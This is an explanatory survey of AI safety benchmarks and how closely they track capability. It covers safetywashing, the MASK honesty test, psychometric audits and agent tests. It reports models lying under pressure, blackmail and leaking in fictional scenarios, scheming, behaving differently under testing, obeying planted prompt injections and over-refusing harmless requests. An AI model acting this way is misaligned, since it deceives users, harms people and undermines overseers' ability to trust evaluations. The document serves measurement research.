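Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence *c*, and let *p* be the share of them that are right. Ren and colleagues split the Brier score for the chosen answers into two terms:

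Brier score = average of (*p* − *c*)² + average of *p*(1 − *p*).

The first term is the calibration error. The second, called refinement, doesn't include the model's stated confidence. If a model is equally confident in every answer, *p* is its accuracy, and the refinement term falls from 0.25 to 0 as accuracy rises from 50% to 100%. This lowers the total even if the calibration error stays the same.

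| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that are right | 90% | 50% |
| Confidence in every answer | 80% | 50% |
| Calibration term | 0.01 | 0 |
| Refinement term | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| Brier score | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| RMS calibration error | 0.10 | 0 |

Model X has a much better Brier score than Model Y because it is more accurate, even though only Y is perfectly calibrated. X would still tie with Y if it assigned just 50% confidence to answers that it gets right 90% of the time. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error avoids this problem because it is the square root of the first term alone.

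The real models fit this pattern. For chat models on MMLU, accuracy had a correlation of 95.5% with Brier scores, after Ren and colleagues reversed the scale so that higher was better, and 20.1% with RMS calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% and 15.2%, respectively. RMS error correlated more strongly with accuracy on other tests, at 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, and 38.6% on medical questions.

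The Brier score still gives a fair comparison of two calibration methods on the same model if accuracy stays about the same. It causes problems when a leaderboard uses it to compare different models.

### How capability gains become safety claims

Safetywashing can happen without any intention to deceive. Ren and colleagues describe a process they call safety by association, in which people treat research as safety work because a safety team or a well-known safety researcher produced it. Another process is public relations, in which a company under pressure to appear responsible can report safety metrics that improve whenever its models become more capable. Academics have a similar incentive, since a grant application may fare better if it describes an advance in capability as a contribution to safety.

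A safety score is useful as advertising only if it correlates highly with capability and also rises noticeably, because few people would be impressed by a gain of half a point. Ren and colleagues therefore look at the slope as well, which is how much a safety score changes for a given change in capability. TruthfulQA had both a high correlation and a steep slope. MACHIAVELLI scores barely changed from one model to another, so they would make poor advertising even if the correlation were high.

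Differential safety progress, the opposite of safetywashing, is improvement in a safety property beyond what general capability gains would bring. If a new model does better on TruthfulQA by exactly as much as its capability would predict, its developer has improved the model without making differential safety progress. Users may still benefit because they get fewer false answers. But the same increase in capability may also make the model more useful to someone planning an attack, so one improved safety score doesn't show that overall risk has fallen.

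### What a high correlation leaves open

Ren and colleagues write that a high correlation means a benchmark "likely measures capabilities rather than distinct safety attributes". This is clearly right for QuALITY, but a high correlation on other tests has at least two other explanations.

Greater capability may improve the safety property itself. A model that knows more facts has fewer gaps to fill with invented ones, and a user who needs correct medical information benefits whether we call the test a safety test or a capability test. In that case the score is a valid measure of something that matters for safety, but a safety team shouldn't get credit for the gain. Correlation alone can't distinguish this case from one where the test has nothing to do with safety.

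The other explanation is that developers of more capable models also do more safety training, because they have more money or because their models came out later, when better methods were available. Suppose one developer makes three small models with safety scores of 42, 41 and 40, from least to most capable. A richer developer makes three larger ones that score 82, 81 and 80. Among each developer's models, safety falls as capability rises, and the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.54, only because the richer developer did more safety work.

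Base models help separate these explanations, because they haven't had the later tuning where developers do most safety training. Their correlations were still high, at 90.5% for QuALITY, 80.4% for GPQA, 70.3% for ETHICS and 69.7% for TruthfulQA, so extra safety training in the bigger models is unlikely to be the main reason for those results. Leaked test questions could still be a reason, and Ren and colleagues mention them as one explanation for TruthfulQA.

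Tuning made much more difference to tests of harmful requests:

| Test | Base models | Chat models |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | −65.5% | −18.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | −79.2% | −31.4% |
| Prompts by an attacking model (TAP) | −78.7% | −42.8% |
| Refusal to help with cyberattacks | −19.6% | +40.4% |

A base model has little tendency to refuse, so a more capable one is probably better at producing the harmful answer. Chat tuning weakened this link between capability and harmful answers, and reversed it on the last test. The correlation therefore depends partly on how developers trained a particular set of models. If most developers began removing dangerous knowledge from their largest models, the figure for WMDP could become positive even if the questions stayed the same.

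*XL-SafetyBench* (2026), a test of safety across countries and languages, gave ten models the same general-knowledge questions in ten languages, for 100 combinations of model and language. Higher knowledge scores went with fewer successful attacks, at a correlation of −0.47. Removing each model's average and each language's average changed the correlation to −0.03, so almost all of the apparent relationship came from overall differences between models or between languages. A pooled correlation can make such differences look like an effect of ability, though this analysis doesn't test what happens when a developer scales up a model.

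### How much 26 models can show

The 26 chat models come from only eight developers, and eight of the models are different sizes of Qwen-1.5. Models from one family share training data and methods, so their results aren't independent evidence. By a standard approximation, a correlation of 81% among 26 independent models would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 62% to 91%. If the models carried only as much information as eight independent ones, the interval would be about 25% to 96%.

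The weak correlations are less certain. Even under the generous assumption of full independence, the −28.4% correlation for one of the jailbreak tests is compatible with a true value from about −60% to +12%. The study supports saying that jailbreak resistance didn't clearly improve with capability in these models, but not that it got worse.

Small samples have misled researchers since the 2024 study. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, measured how often models correctly recognise harmless records of an AI agent's behaviour as harmless. This rate had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU scores in their first nine models, but only 0.16 with twenty models. Desai and colleagues account for related models by resampling whole model families when they calculate uncertainty. This would have been a better guide for the 2024 data too, because that study's sensitivity analysis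 left out benchmarks one at a time but did not leave out model families.

The models in the study range from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, and almost any test that requires reading will separate the smallest from the largest. Someone choosing a product, though, usually compares a few models of similar ability, and a safety test may rank these quite differently from a capability test even if the two tests agree over the whole range. Ren and colleagues left out most closed models because their calculations needed probabilities that those models' developers don't provide. They did estimate a capabilities score for OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it was well above that of every open model in the study.

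### What Ren and colleagues recommend

Ren and colleagues make three recommendations in the preprint:

- Creators of a new safety benchmark should report its capabilities correlation.
- They should look for safety properties that don't simply follow capability and design benchmarks around those.
- Developers shouldn't claim that a model is safer unless they have made differential progress, and they should recheck the correlations as training methods change.

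The last point answers part of the objection about safety training. The conference version also states that the correlations depend on the choice of models and capability tests. Ren and colleagues suggest calculating them separately for each class of model, such as base models, chat models and models trained against attacks. This helps, but chat models from different developers can still have had very different amounts of safety training.

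The study also accepts that a high correlation can be good news. If a safety test measures something real and scores rise with scale, larger models may largely solve the problem, and researchers can work on something else. The conference version therefore advises researchers to choose benchmarks with low correlations but to develop training methods that raise those correlations. For example, a researcher might choose to work on jailbreaks because scaling doesn't help, then find a training method that works better on larger models. Jailbreak resistance would then improve with scale.

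A simpler proposal is to keep the tests and agree to compare safety methods only on the same model, but Ren and colleagues doubt that such norms last. Early research on how image classifiers handle corrupted pictures used metrics that controlled for general accuracy, but later work gradually stopped using them. Ren and colleagues would rather build the control into the metric, as RMS calibration error does by leaving out the refinement term.

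Reporting the correlation is the easiest recommendation to follow. A harness that runs both kinds of test already has the necessary scores, so its maintainers could print the figure beside each safety column with almost no extra work. Setting a target for low correlation would be riskier, because noise alone can produce a low figure, as with the test marked by coin toss. A benchmark's creator could also get a low figure by including more small models with heavy safety training. Ren and colleagues note that a low figure may simply mean there are too few questions to detect progress.

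Some readers have nonetheless treated a low correlation with capability as an endorsement of a test. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reuses the 2024 data and calls nine of the tests "safetywashing-proof", including BBQ, sycophancy and three jailbreak tests. The three jailbreak tests correlated clearly with one another, but many of the other pairs correlated very little, so apart from capability, the tests don't measure a single quality that could be called safety.

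### MASK, a test that separates honesty from knowledge

TruthfulQA does not distinguish between a model that says something false because it doesn't know better and one that knows the statement is false. Several members of the 2024 team helped build a test that does. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines a lie as a statement that contradicts the speaker's own belief and is meant to make someone else accept it. By this definition, a model that repeats a myth it believes is inaccurate but honest.

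The benchmark has 1,500 examples, of which 500 are private so that developers can't train on them. Each starts with a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test then works as follows:

1. The model receives a prompt that gives it a reason to lie, for example a request to write a press statement for someone whom the truth would embarrass.
2. In separate conversations, the model answers a neutral question about the same fact three times. For yes-or-no facts, it also answers two indirect questions.
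3. A second language model reads all the responses and records which version of the proposition each one supports, if any.
4. A program compares the statement made under pressure with the belief, which gives the honesty result, and the belief with the truth, which gives the accuracy result.

A model that answers the neutral questions inconsistently counts as having no belief, and one that avoids the issue under pressure counts as evasive, but neither counts as lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure in the dataset, including private facts that the model's instructions tell it to misrepresent, requests to invent statistics, half-written drafts that already contain falsehoods, and conversations in which the model has to repeat or abandon an earlier lie.

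None of the main models was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. Among the ten models whose lying rates the paper lists, Grok 2 lied most often (63.0% of cases) and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often (26.6%). GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Across 27 models, training compute had a correlation of 87.3% with accuracy and −59.9% with honesty. The same set of questions thus produced a score that rises with scale and another that doesn't, as recommended in 2024.

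Two checks support the automatic marking. Human labels on 150 examples matched it in 86.4% of cases. When Ren, Agarwal and colleagues asked GPT-4o afterwards, outside its role, whether it had lied, its answers matched the labels 83.6% of the time.

The −59.9% figure needs to be read with more caution, partly because of the scoring rule. The honesty score is 1 minus the share of examples on which a model lies, so examples on which it has no consistent belief count as honest. Larger models have consistent beliefs more often, so they have more opportunities to lie. Suppose a small model has a belief on 50% of examples and lies on half of those, while a large one has a belief on 90% and lies on 40% of those. The large model lies less often when it has a belief, but its overall lying rate is 36%, against 25% for the small one. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues avoid this problem in part of their analysis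 by leaving out the examples without a belief.

Evasive answers also raise the score, so a model that never gave a straight answer would appear perfectly honest. Because many of the prompts instruct the model to mislead, a model that follows instructions better may lie more. Lying on instruction is still a safety problem, since an operator could exploit it, but it differs from deceiving people for the model's own purposes.

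Fairly simple interventions also improved honesty. An extra instruction to be honest raised the honesty score by 12.2 percentage points for Llama-2-7B and 8.8 for Llama-2-13B. Training that pushed the models' internal activity towards patterns associated with honest answers raised it by 6.6 and 13.1 points respectively. Neither method eliminated lying, but the gains came without any increase in model size, so they are much better candidates for differential safety progress than a higher TruthfulQA score from a larger model.

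### Evidence from newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the full set of 2024 tests on models from 2025 and 2026, but several narrower studies give some idea of what has changed.

*PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how strongly AI agents tend towards dangerous actions, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a model's rating on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer. Gemini 2.5 Pro had one of the highest ratings and also one of the strongest tendencies towards dangerous actions. Claude 4 Sonnet was much safer than most of the models rated above it. LMArena was previously called Chatbot Arena, and the 2024 study counted it among its alignment tests.

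Wang and colleagues come closer to a replication. They measured capability as the average of standardised MMLU and GPQA results and compared it with two kinds of safe behaviour: avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, and refusing forbidden requests inside jailbreak prompts. They began with 21 models released in 2024 and 2025, then extended the comparison to about 40.

| Correlation with capability | First 21 models | About 40 models |
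|---|---|---|
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

Both figures moved toward capable models being safer, but the changes are small enough to be due to chance. The 2024 study found negative correlations for its three jailbreak tests, so the +0.34 correlation could mean that developers now give their most capable models better safety training. It could also reflect differences in the attacks and in the selection of models.

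Comparing models from the same developer is more informative because it removes some of the differences in money and policy. For the six developers with at least four models in the larger sample, the correlations between capability and safety were some positive and some negative, averaging −0.14 for blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for jailbreaks. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on who made them, as one would expect if developers' choices affect these behaviours. However, Wang and colleagues caution that each developer contributed few models and that exam results may miss the abilities an agent needs.

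These newer tests cover agents' behaviour and jailbreaks, areas where the 2024 study found little benefit from scaling. They don't show whether scores on the knowledge-like tests at the top of the 2024 study's table still follow capability as closely. The psychometric audits of 2026 cover more tests, but they mainly measure whether safety benchmarks agree with one another.

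## What the 2026 audits of safety benchmarks found

A single safety score makes sense only if different safety tests mostly identify the same models as safe. Ren and colleagues compared safety tests with capability tests, and in 2026 several teams compared safety tests with one another, using methods from psychometrics, the study of how to measure human abilities and traits. They found that the tests often give conflicting results, and that some well-known ones tend to rank models in opposite orders.

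### Item response theory

A pass rate counts every question equally, including questions that nearly every model passes. Item response theory estimates how hard each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones, along with the ability of each test-taker. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied it to safety tests by treating models as test-takers and safe responses as correct answers. In the two-parameter version that they use, the probability that a model passes an item is

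*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here θ is the model's ability, on a scale with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The difficulty *b* is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of passing, and the discrimination *a* is how sharply that chance rises with ability near *b*. "Ability" means only a tendency to give the response the benchmark counts as correct, which on an over-refusal test is a helpful answer.

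Suppose an item asks for a scam email inside a story and has a difficulty of 0.5. The chance of a refusal depends on the discrimination as follows:

| Model's ability | Sharp item (*a* = 1.5) | Blunt item (*a* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 18% | 38% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 62% |

The sharp item provides much more information about the model. Statisticians calculate an item's information as *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). For a model with an ability of 0.5, this is 0.56 for the sharp item and 0.06 for the blunt one, so one sharp item provides about as much information as nine blunt ones.

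This makes much shorter tests possible. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues chose each question based on the model's previous answers. About ten questions reproduced the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94, at 1% to 3% of the usual cost. A harness could fill a safety column using so few questions, but the short test would keep any faults of the long one.

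The method can also expose a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. A model that passes hard items but fails easy ones has an unlikely pattern of answers, even if its pass rate looks normal. The researchers instructed models to be extra cautious either in their weakest category of harm or whenever a trigger phrase appeared. The check detected 90% and 97% of these runs, respectively, but also flagged 10% of ordinary models. It detected only 35% of runs in which a model was extra cautious throughout, because such a model looks like an ordinary cautious one. Also comparing each model with its earlier ability estimate raised detection to 94–97% in every condition. All of these models were following a prompt, and a model that learned the behaviour in training might be harder to detect.

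### Three factors in eight tests

To test whether safety is one quality, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimated eight abilities, one per benchmark, for each of the 134 models with a valid score on every question. They then used factor analysis to look for a few hidden qualities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among the eight abilities.

A one-factor model explained 47% of the variation and fitted badly, scoring 0.32 on a standard measure of misfit where a close fit is below 0.06. Two factors explained 69% and three explained 77%. The three-factor model was the first to pass the usual threshold of 0.95 on the comparative fit index, with a score of 0.97.

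| Factor | Benchmarks | How the benchmarks mark answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench, AHB and, in reverse, OR-Bench-Hard | A language model judges |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA, Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model; a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench, Health-ORSC | String matching |

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both consist of harmful requests, and models' abilities on the two had a correlation of 0.89. Publishing both scores therefore adds little information about which models refuse more than publishing one. Each correlated at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, which tests whether models refuse harmless requests. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so a gain on HarmBench will often come with a loss on OR-Bench-Hard.

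The loss isn't inevitable. A correlation of −0.7 accounts for about half of the variation between models, so some could still do well on both tests. The correlation was also measured across different models, not over the training of a single model. A developer who taught a model to tell the two kinds of request apart could improve both scores, while one who made it more cautious would improve only the HarmBench score. Readers can't tell these two approaches apart from a table that includes HarmBench but not OR-Bench-Hard.

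Averaging the tests also hides the difference. Across HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, the average correlation between pairs was −0.18. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score, the correlation rose to 0.78, and a short test could reproduce the composite much more accurately. But the reversed composite measures how much a model refuses. Because a model gains points by refusing harmless requests, a higher score is not necessarily better, even though the tests correlate more strongly.

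The truthfulness factor was almost uncorrelated with refusal strictness (0.01), while contextual harm had a correlation of 0.65 with it. The factor names are the researchers' own summaries, and some fit loosely. For instance, Do-Not-Answer is a set of requests that a model should refuse, but it falls under truthfulness.

The last column of the table shows that the three groups of benchmarks differ in how answers are marked as well as in their questions, which is another reason for caution. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, for example, are the only two marked by string matching, so they may fall in the same group partly because string matching makes the same mistakes on both. Marking methods also differ in reliability. When the researchers reran the same models, the marks changed on a median of 25% of TruthfulQA items but only 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items. Marking all eight benchmarks with the same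 judge would show how much of the grouping remains.

A shared judge can't easily explain the refusal trade-off, though. A judge that labeled too many responses as refusals would raise HarmBench scores and lower OR-Bench-Hard scores for every model, which alone wouldn't create a correlation across models.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are confident that there are at least two factors but leave open whether there is a third. A separate analysis of individual questions ruled out a single factor but gave mixed results on a third. Two factors did best on one criterion, but predictions for new models kept improving up to three factors and improved only slightly beyond that. The number of factors also depends on the choice of benchmarks. Ten more tests like HarmBench would increase the share that one factor explains, and tests of flattery or of behaviour as an agent, which this suite lacks, might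 add factors.

### Whether capability is one quality

Scores on capability benchmarks correlate with each other much more strongly than scores on safety benchmarks do. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026) ran a factor analysis of 156 models' scores on ten widely used capability benchmarks, using data from the testing company Artificial Analysis. They needed only one factor, which explained 75% of the variation and was strongly related to every benchmark.

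The contrast between this 75% and the 47% for safety is real, but the figures make it look too simple, as if capability were one thing and safety several. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) analysed 4,395 models from Hugging Face's leaderboard on 19 hard reasoning tasks. A conventional analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that its five factors explained together. Model size predicted nearly half of the differences between models on that factor, and Kearns argues that such a factor is largely a stand-in for size.

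Kearns's preferred analysis includes model size and assumes that scores follow an S-shaped curve, as in item response theory. It produced three sizeable factors, with shares of 41%, 36% and 14%. A version with the curve but without size gave almost the same three, so the curve seems to be the main reason the dominant factor broke up. Some of the gap between 75% and 47% in the comparison with safety could therefore come from the method, because Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also assume an S-shaped curve, whereas Haznitrama and colleagues analyse ordinary benchmark scores.

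The signs of the correlations are better evidence. Kearns's 19 tasks all correlated positively with one another, with correlations from 0.11 to 0.93 and an average of 0.64, or 0.48 after adjusting for size. Averaging these tasks may blur some distinctions, but higher scores on one task don't usually go with lower scores on another. Some pairs of safety tests, by contrast, have correlations below −0.6. Reversing a score can't remove that conflict, because users want a model both to refuse harmful requests and to answer harmless ones.

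### A constant answer that beats five models

Capability could still affect safety scores in ways that depend on the arithmetic. Wang and colleagues examined four tests of AI agents, using up to 22 models from nine developers. One of these tests, R-Judge, gives a model 571 records of what agents did and asks whether each was safe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision (the share of the model's "unsafe" verdicts that are right) with recall (the share of unsafe records that it catches):

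F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

A program that labels every record "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, the share of records that are unsafe. Its F1 is therefore 2π/(1 + π). In R-Judge, 301 of the 571 records are unsafe, so π is 0.527 and the program would score 0.690. If 80% of the records were unsafe, it would score 0.89. Five of the 21 models with usable results scored below 0.690, between 0.30 and 0.57, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent.

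F1 does not directly count harmless records that are correctly identified. Balanced accuracy does, because it averages specificity (the share of harmless records correctly identified) with the share of unsafe records correctly identified. Figures marked "about" in this table are calculated from the published ones.

| | Harmless records recognised | Unsafe records caught | Balanced accuracy | F1 |
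|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "unsafe" | 0% | 100% | 0.50 | 0.690 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4% | about 100% | 0.52 | about 0.70 |
| o3-mini | 97% | about 55% | 0.76 | 0.702 |

Llama-3.1-8B, a small Meta model, labeled nearly every record unsafe. OpenAI's o3-mini rarely flagged a safe record but missed almost half of the unsafe ones. Their F1 scores are nearly the same, although the two models would behave very differently as agent monitors.

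The choice of metric also determines whether R-Judge looks like a capability test. Wang and colleagues compared each metric with MMLU and GPQA scores across 20 models:

| R-Judge metric | Correlation with MMLU | Correlation with GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | +0.76 | +0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | +0.71 | +0.49 |
| Unsafe records caught | +0.40 | +0.32 |
| Harmless records recognised | +0.16 | +0.07 |

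Balanced accuracy correlates with MMLU much more strongly than either of the two shares it averages, the share of unsafe records flagged and the share of harmless records passed. This is probably because models differ in how readily they call something unsafe. A model that flags fewer records does better on the harmless ones and worse on the unsafe ones. Averaging the two shares partly cancels this effect and leaves a clearer measure of how well the model tells the records apart, which more knowledgeable models do better. The difference between metrics held when the researchers left out each developer in turn. A benchmark's capabilities correlation therefore means little unless its creators also name the metric.

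### Agent tests that rank the same models differently

R-Judge tests the model as a monitor, while the other three tests have it act as an agent. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant hostile instructions in material the agent reads, such as an email, and check whether it obeys them. AgentHarm asks the agent to carry out harmful tasks and measures how much of each one it completes. Wang and colleagues had AgentDojo results for only five models, too few to compare, but 18 models completed R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. In this selection, higher scores indicate safer behavior.

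| Model | R-Judge: harmless records recognised | InjecAgent: resistance to planted instructions | AgentHarm: harmful work left undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 |

Of the 18 models, a different one came first on each test. Llama-3.1-8B came first on AgentHarm, last on R-Judge and second to last on InjecAgent. Its AgentHarm result may be partly due to incompetence, because an agent that attempts a harmful task and fails counts as safe. Incompetence doesn't explain the whole ranking, since AgentHarm scores had a 0.69 correlation with a separate measure of how often the models refused.

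InjecAgent has a similar problem with answers the scorer can't read. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 answers were usable, and it resisted the planted instructions in 32% of those. Counting the unusable answers as safe would raise its score to 74%, and counting them as successful attacks would lower it to 12%. Stronger models produced more usable answers, so how a harness counts unusable ones will affect how closely the safety score follows capability.

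*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* reports even less agreement. The study ran twelve models on four benchmarks and calculated Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all the rankings are identical and 0 if they don't agree at all. The result was 0.10, and four unrelated rankings would give 0.25 on average, so there was no sign of a shared order. However, twelve models is a small sample, and Wang and colleagues also used three of the four benchmarks, so the two studies partly repeat each other.

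The tests may disagree because they measure different behaviours, because the results are noisy, or because a test is faulty. Wang and colleagues checked for noise by splitting each test's questions in half at random. The two halves ranked the models almost identically, so the choice of questions is unlikely to explain the disagreement. But they ran each model only once per test, so they don't know how much the scores would change in a second run.

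Safety scores also depend on the setting. According to the *Taxonomy*, removing a single tool in one study cut the rate of scheming, in which an agent covertly pursues its own aims, from 59% to 3%. In another study it cites, attacks on a coding benchmark succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a centrally managed team of agents. In cases like these, a safety score describes a model together with its tools and surroundings, but a table with one row per model omits the tools and surroundings. The *Taxonomy* notes that 26 of the 40 benchmarks it examined give agents only a restricted set of tools, which makes it hard to tell a safe agent from one that had no chance to do damage.

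### A trade-off that disappeared

Across 18 models, Wang and colleagues found almost no correlation (+0.02) between recognising harmless records on R-Judge and avoiding harmful work on AgentHarm. Earlier in the project, when they had results for only seven models, the correlation was −0.64. Models that were better at recognising harmless records did more harmful work, which seemed to reflect the familiar trade-off between caution and usefulness.

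Seven models are too few to give a reliable correlation. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would have a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, about 14% of the time. When the researchers drew random groups of seven from their 18 models, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. The correlation across all 18 models is also uncertain, because leaving out one developer could move it as low as −0.22 or as high as +0.39. The data no longer support a trade-off between these two tests, but they don't rule out a moderate one.

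Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' evidence for a trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones is much stronger, since it comes from 134 models. Wang and colleagues found no link between AgentHarm scores and over-refusal in 17 models, but this is only weak counterevidence. They used an easier over-refusal test, on which all but two models refused at most 15% of harmless requests, so there was little variation to explain.

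### What a good score predicts elsewhere

A safety score is more useful if it predicts behaviour outside its own test. Wang and colleagues compared three of their agent tests with three other measures: success at retail customer-service tasks, avoidance of blackmail and leaks, and resistance to jailbreaks. To remove the influence of general knowledge, they ranked the models on each measure, subtracted the part of each ranking that MMLU and GPQA scores predicted, and correlated the remainders.

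| Score | Task success | Avoiding blackmail and leaks | Resisting jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-Judge (harmless records recognised) | −0.09 | +0.37 | −0.11 |
| InjecAgent | +0.16 | +0.28 | +0.21 |
| AgentHarm | −0.23 | +0.13 | +0.72 |

Only the correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreak scores stands out. Both tests measure whether a model helps with harmful requests, so the correlation suggests that they measure the same thing and doesn't show that AgentHarm measures safety in general. The correlation is also somewhat fragile. Resampling whole developers gave an interval from +0.17 to +0.97. If the two models without AgentHarm scores had both scored very safely, the correlation would fall to +0.46 and the interval would include zero.

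The small correlations are harder to interpret because the study had only 18 models. It had an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.62, but only about a 35% chance of detecting one of 0.4. A model's AgentHarm score might therefore help predict whether it would resort to blackmail, and this study would probably have missed the link. The R-Judge correlation with blackmail and leaks also depends on the metric. Across the 18 models common to all the tests, it was +0.41 for harmless records recognised and −0.46 for unsafe records caught.

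Across the same 20 models, those with more general knowledge tended to succeed at more tasks (a correlation of +0.60) but to avoid blackmail and leaks less often (−0.41). The gap between the two correlations persisted however the data were resampled. It may be smaller for current models, since the negative correlation was weaker in the larger sample of about 40, but the researchers didn't measure task success for the models they added. Mistral-Large chose blackmail or leaking in 85% of its decisions, compared with 1% for o3-mini.

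Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, criticise tests that describe a situation in a few lines and ask the model what it would do. An agent in that situation would have to find the important facts in a mass of emails, files and chat messages. It could take many more actions than the two or three the test offers, and its environment would respond to each one. Its internal processing would also differ, because software around the model organises its planning and memory. A model's answer may therefore be a poor guide to its behaviour as an agent, and a high score would then lack construct validity, meaning it wouldn't measure the property it is said to measure.

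Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young accept that whether a model's test answers predict its actions is still an open empirical question. Their argument is strongest for tests such as ETHICS and MACHIAVELLI, which use described situations. It is weaker for HarmBench, because when a user asks for dangerous instructions, the answer itself can be the harm. There is also some evidence against their argument, since models that refused harmful requests in AgentHarm, which gives them tools, tended to refuse them in jailbreak tests, which give them only a chat window. There is no comparable evidence that a model's answers about blackmail or self-preservation predict its actions.

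### Testing a score on models known to differ

Correlations between tests can't show which test is right. *When No Benchmark Exists* (Gautam, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) instead tests experimentally whether a safety score responds to a known difference between models. It paired ordinary models of three sizes with versions of the same size in which the internal pattern that makes them refuse had been removed. Comparing models of equal size keeps general capability roughly constant, which the correlation studies could only attempt with statistics.

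Their tool, SimpleAudit, uses three models. An "auditor" model holds a conversation with the model under test, and a judge model rates the result from 0, for the most severe failure, to 4. The tool converts the average rating to a scale of 0 to 100. Gautam and colleagues required three things of the score, and tested them on eight Norwegian scenarios about safety and law:

- It should separate the ordinary models from the altered ones. With reasonably capable auditors and judges, a randomly chosen run of an ordinary model outscored one of its altered twin at least 89% of the time, and in some configurations always.
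- It should depend mainly on the model under test. The share of variation linked to that model, after allowing for the other two, was 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. These shares overlap, so they don't add up to 1.
- It should be stable. A single run of an ordinary model was typically 8.3 points away from the average of ten runs, and the average of nine runs was within 0.9 points.

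The auditor affects scores enough to matter in any table that compares models. A weak auditor doesn't put the models under pressure, while a very strong one pushes even the safer models towards failure, so the differences between models shrink. Two harnesses with the same scenarios but different auditors could therefore lead to different conclusions about whether one model is clearly safer than another.

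The researchers compared two families of models, Borealis and Gemma 3, on 36 Norwegian scenarios. The largest Borealis model scored 6 points higher than the Gemma model of the same size and had a lower rate of critical failures overall (15.3% against 22.8%). On the language scenarios, however, its critical failure rate was 3.8 percentage points higher than the Gemma model's. A buyer who needed a model mainly for language work might reasonably choose the Gemma model despite its lower total score. Even the best model averaged only 43.7 out of 100.

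Passing the check shows that a score responds to refusal training, the only difference between the paired models. It doesn't show that the score would detect deception, flattery or an agent that ignores its limits. A score that only counted refusals might well pass, and it would be highest for a model that refused everything. Adding a third version of each model, trained to refuse too much, would catch that mistake.

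## Public scoreboards that rank models on both

Several organisations now publish safety rankings of the latest commercial models. Some show capability scores beside the safety ranking, some combine the two into one total, and others report only safety. Safety tests often disagree about which models are safe, so a ranking depends on which tests the publisher chose and how it combined them.

### The AI Dashboard

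The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, launched its AI Dashboard in late 2025. It runs the tests itself and ranks models on three separate indexes, for text, vision and risk. The text and vision indexes measure capability and average five benchmarks each. The Risk Index runs from 0 to 100, and a lower score is safer. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the six tests that it averages:

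| Test | What a worse score means |
|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (refusal set) | The model gives more useful answers to biology questions that could serve medicine or a weapon |
| Agent Red Teaming | Jailbreaks work on the model more often |
| Humanity's Last Exam (miscalibration) | The model is more overconfident on hard academic questions |
| MASK | The model lies more readily under pressure |
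| MACHIAVELLI | The model deceives and exploits others more in text-based scenarios |
| TextQuests Harm | The model does more harm in text adventure games |

These scores share a scale but measure largely different things. Suppose two models tie on four of the tests, but one scores 10 on jailbreaks and 60 on overconfidence, while the other scores 60 and 10. Their Risk Index is the same, but a company that lets an agent read its email should avoid the second model, and a student who wants reliable answers should avoid the first. Even with equal weights, the tests with the widest spread of scores also affect the ranking most.

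None of the six tests counts unnecessary refusals. A model could lower its risk score by refusing every biology question and evading every awkward one, since MASK doesn't treat evasion as lying. Refusing everything would show up in the capability indexes, but refusing only harmless questions about viruses probably wouldn't. The side-by-side layout is more useful for adventure games, which appear in both the text index and the Risk Index. Readers can check whether a model did little harm while making progress or only because it made none.

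When the dashboard launched, Google's Gemini 3 Pro ranked first on text and vision but ninth on risk. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged second place on the two capability indexes and was the safest model, with a risk score of 33.6. A composite score weighted mostly toward capability could have ranked Gemini 3 Pro first and hidden its ninth place on risk.

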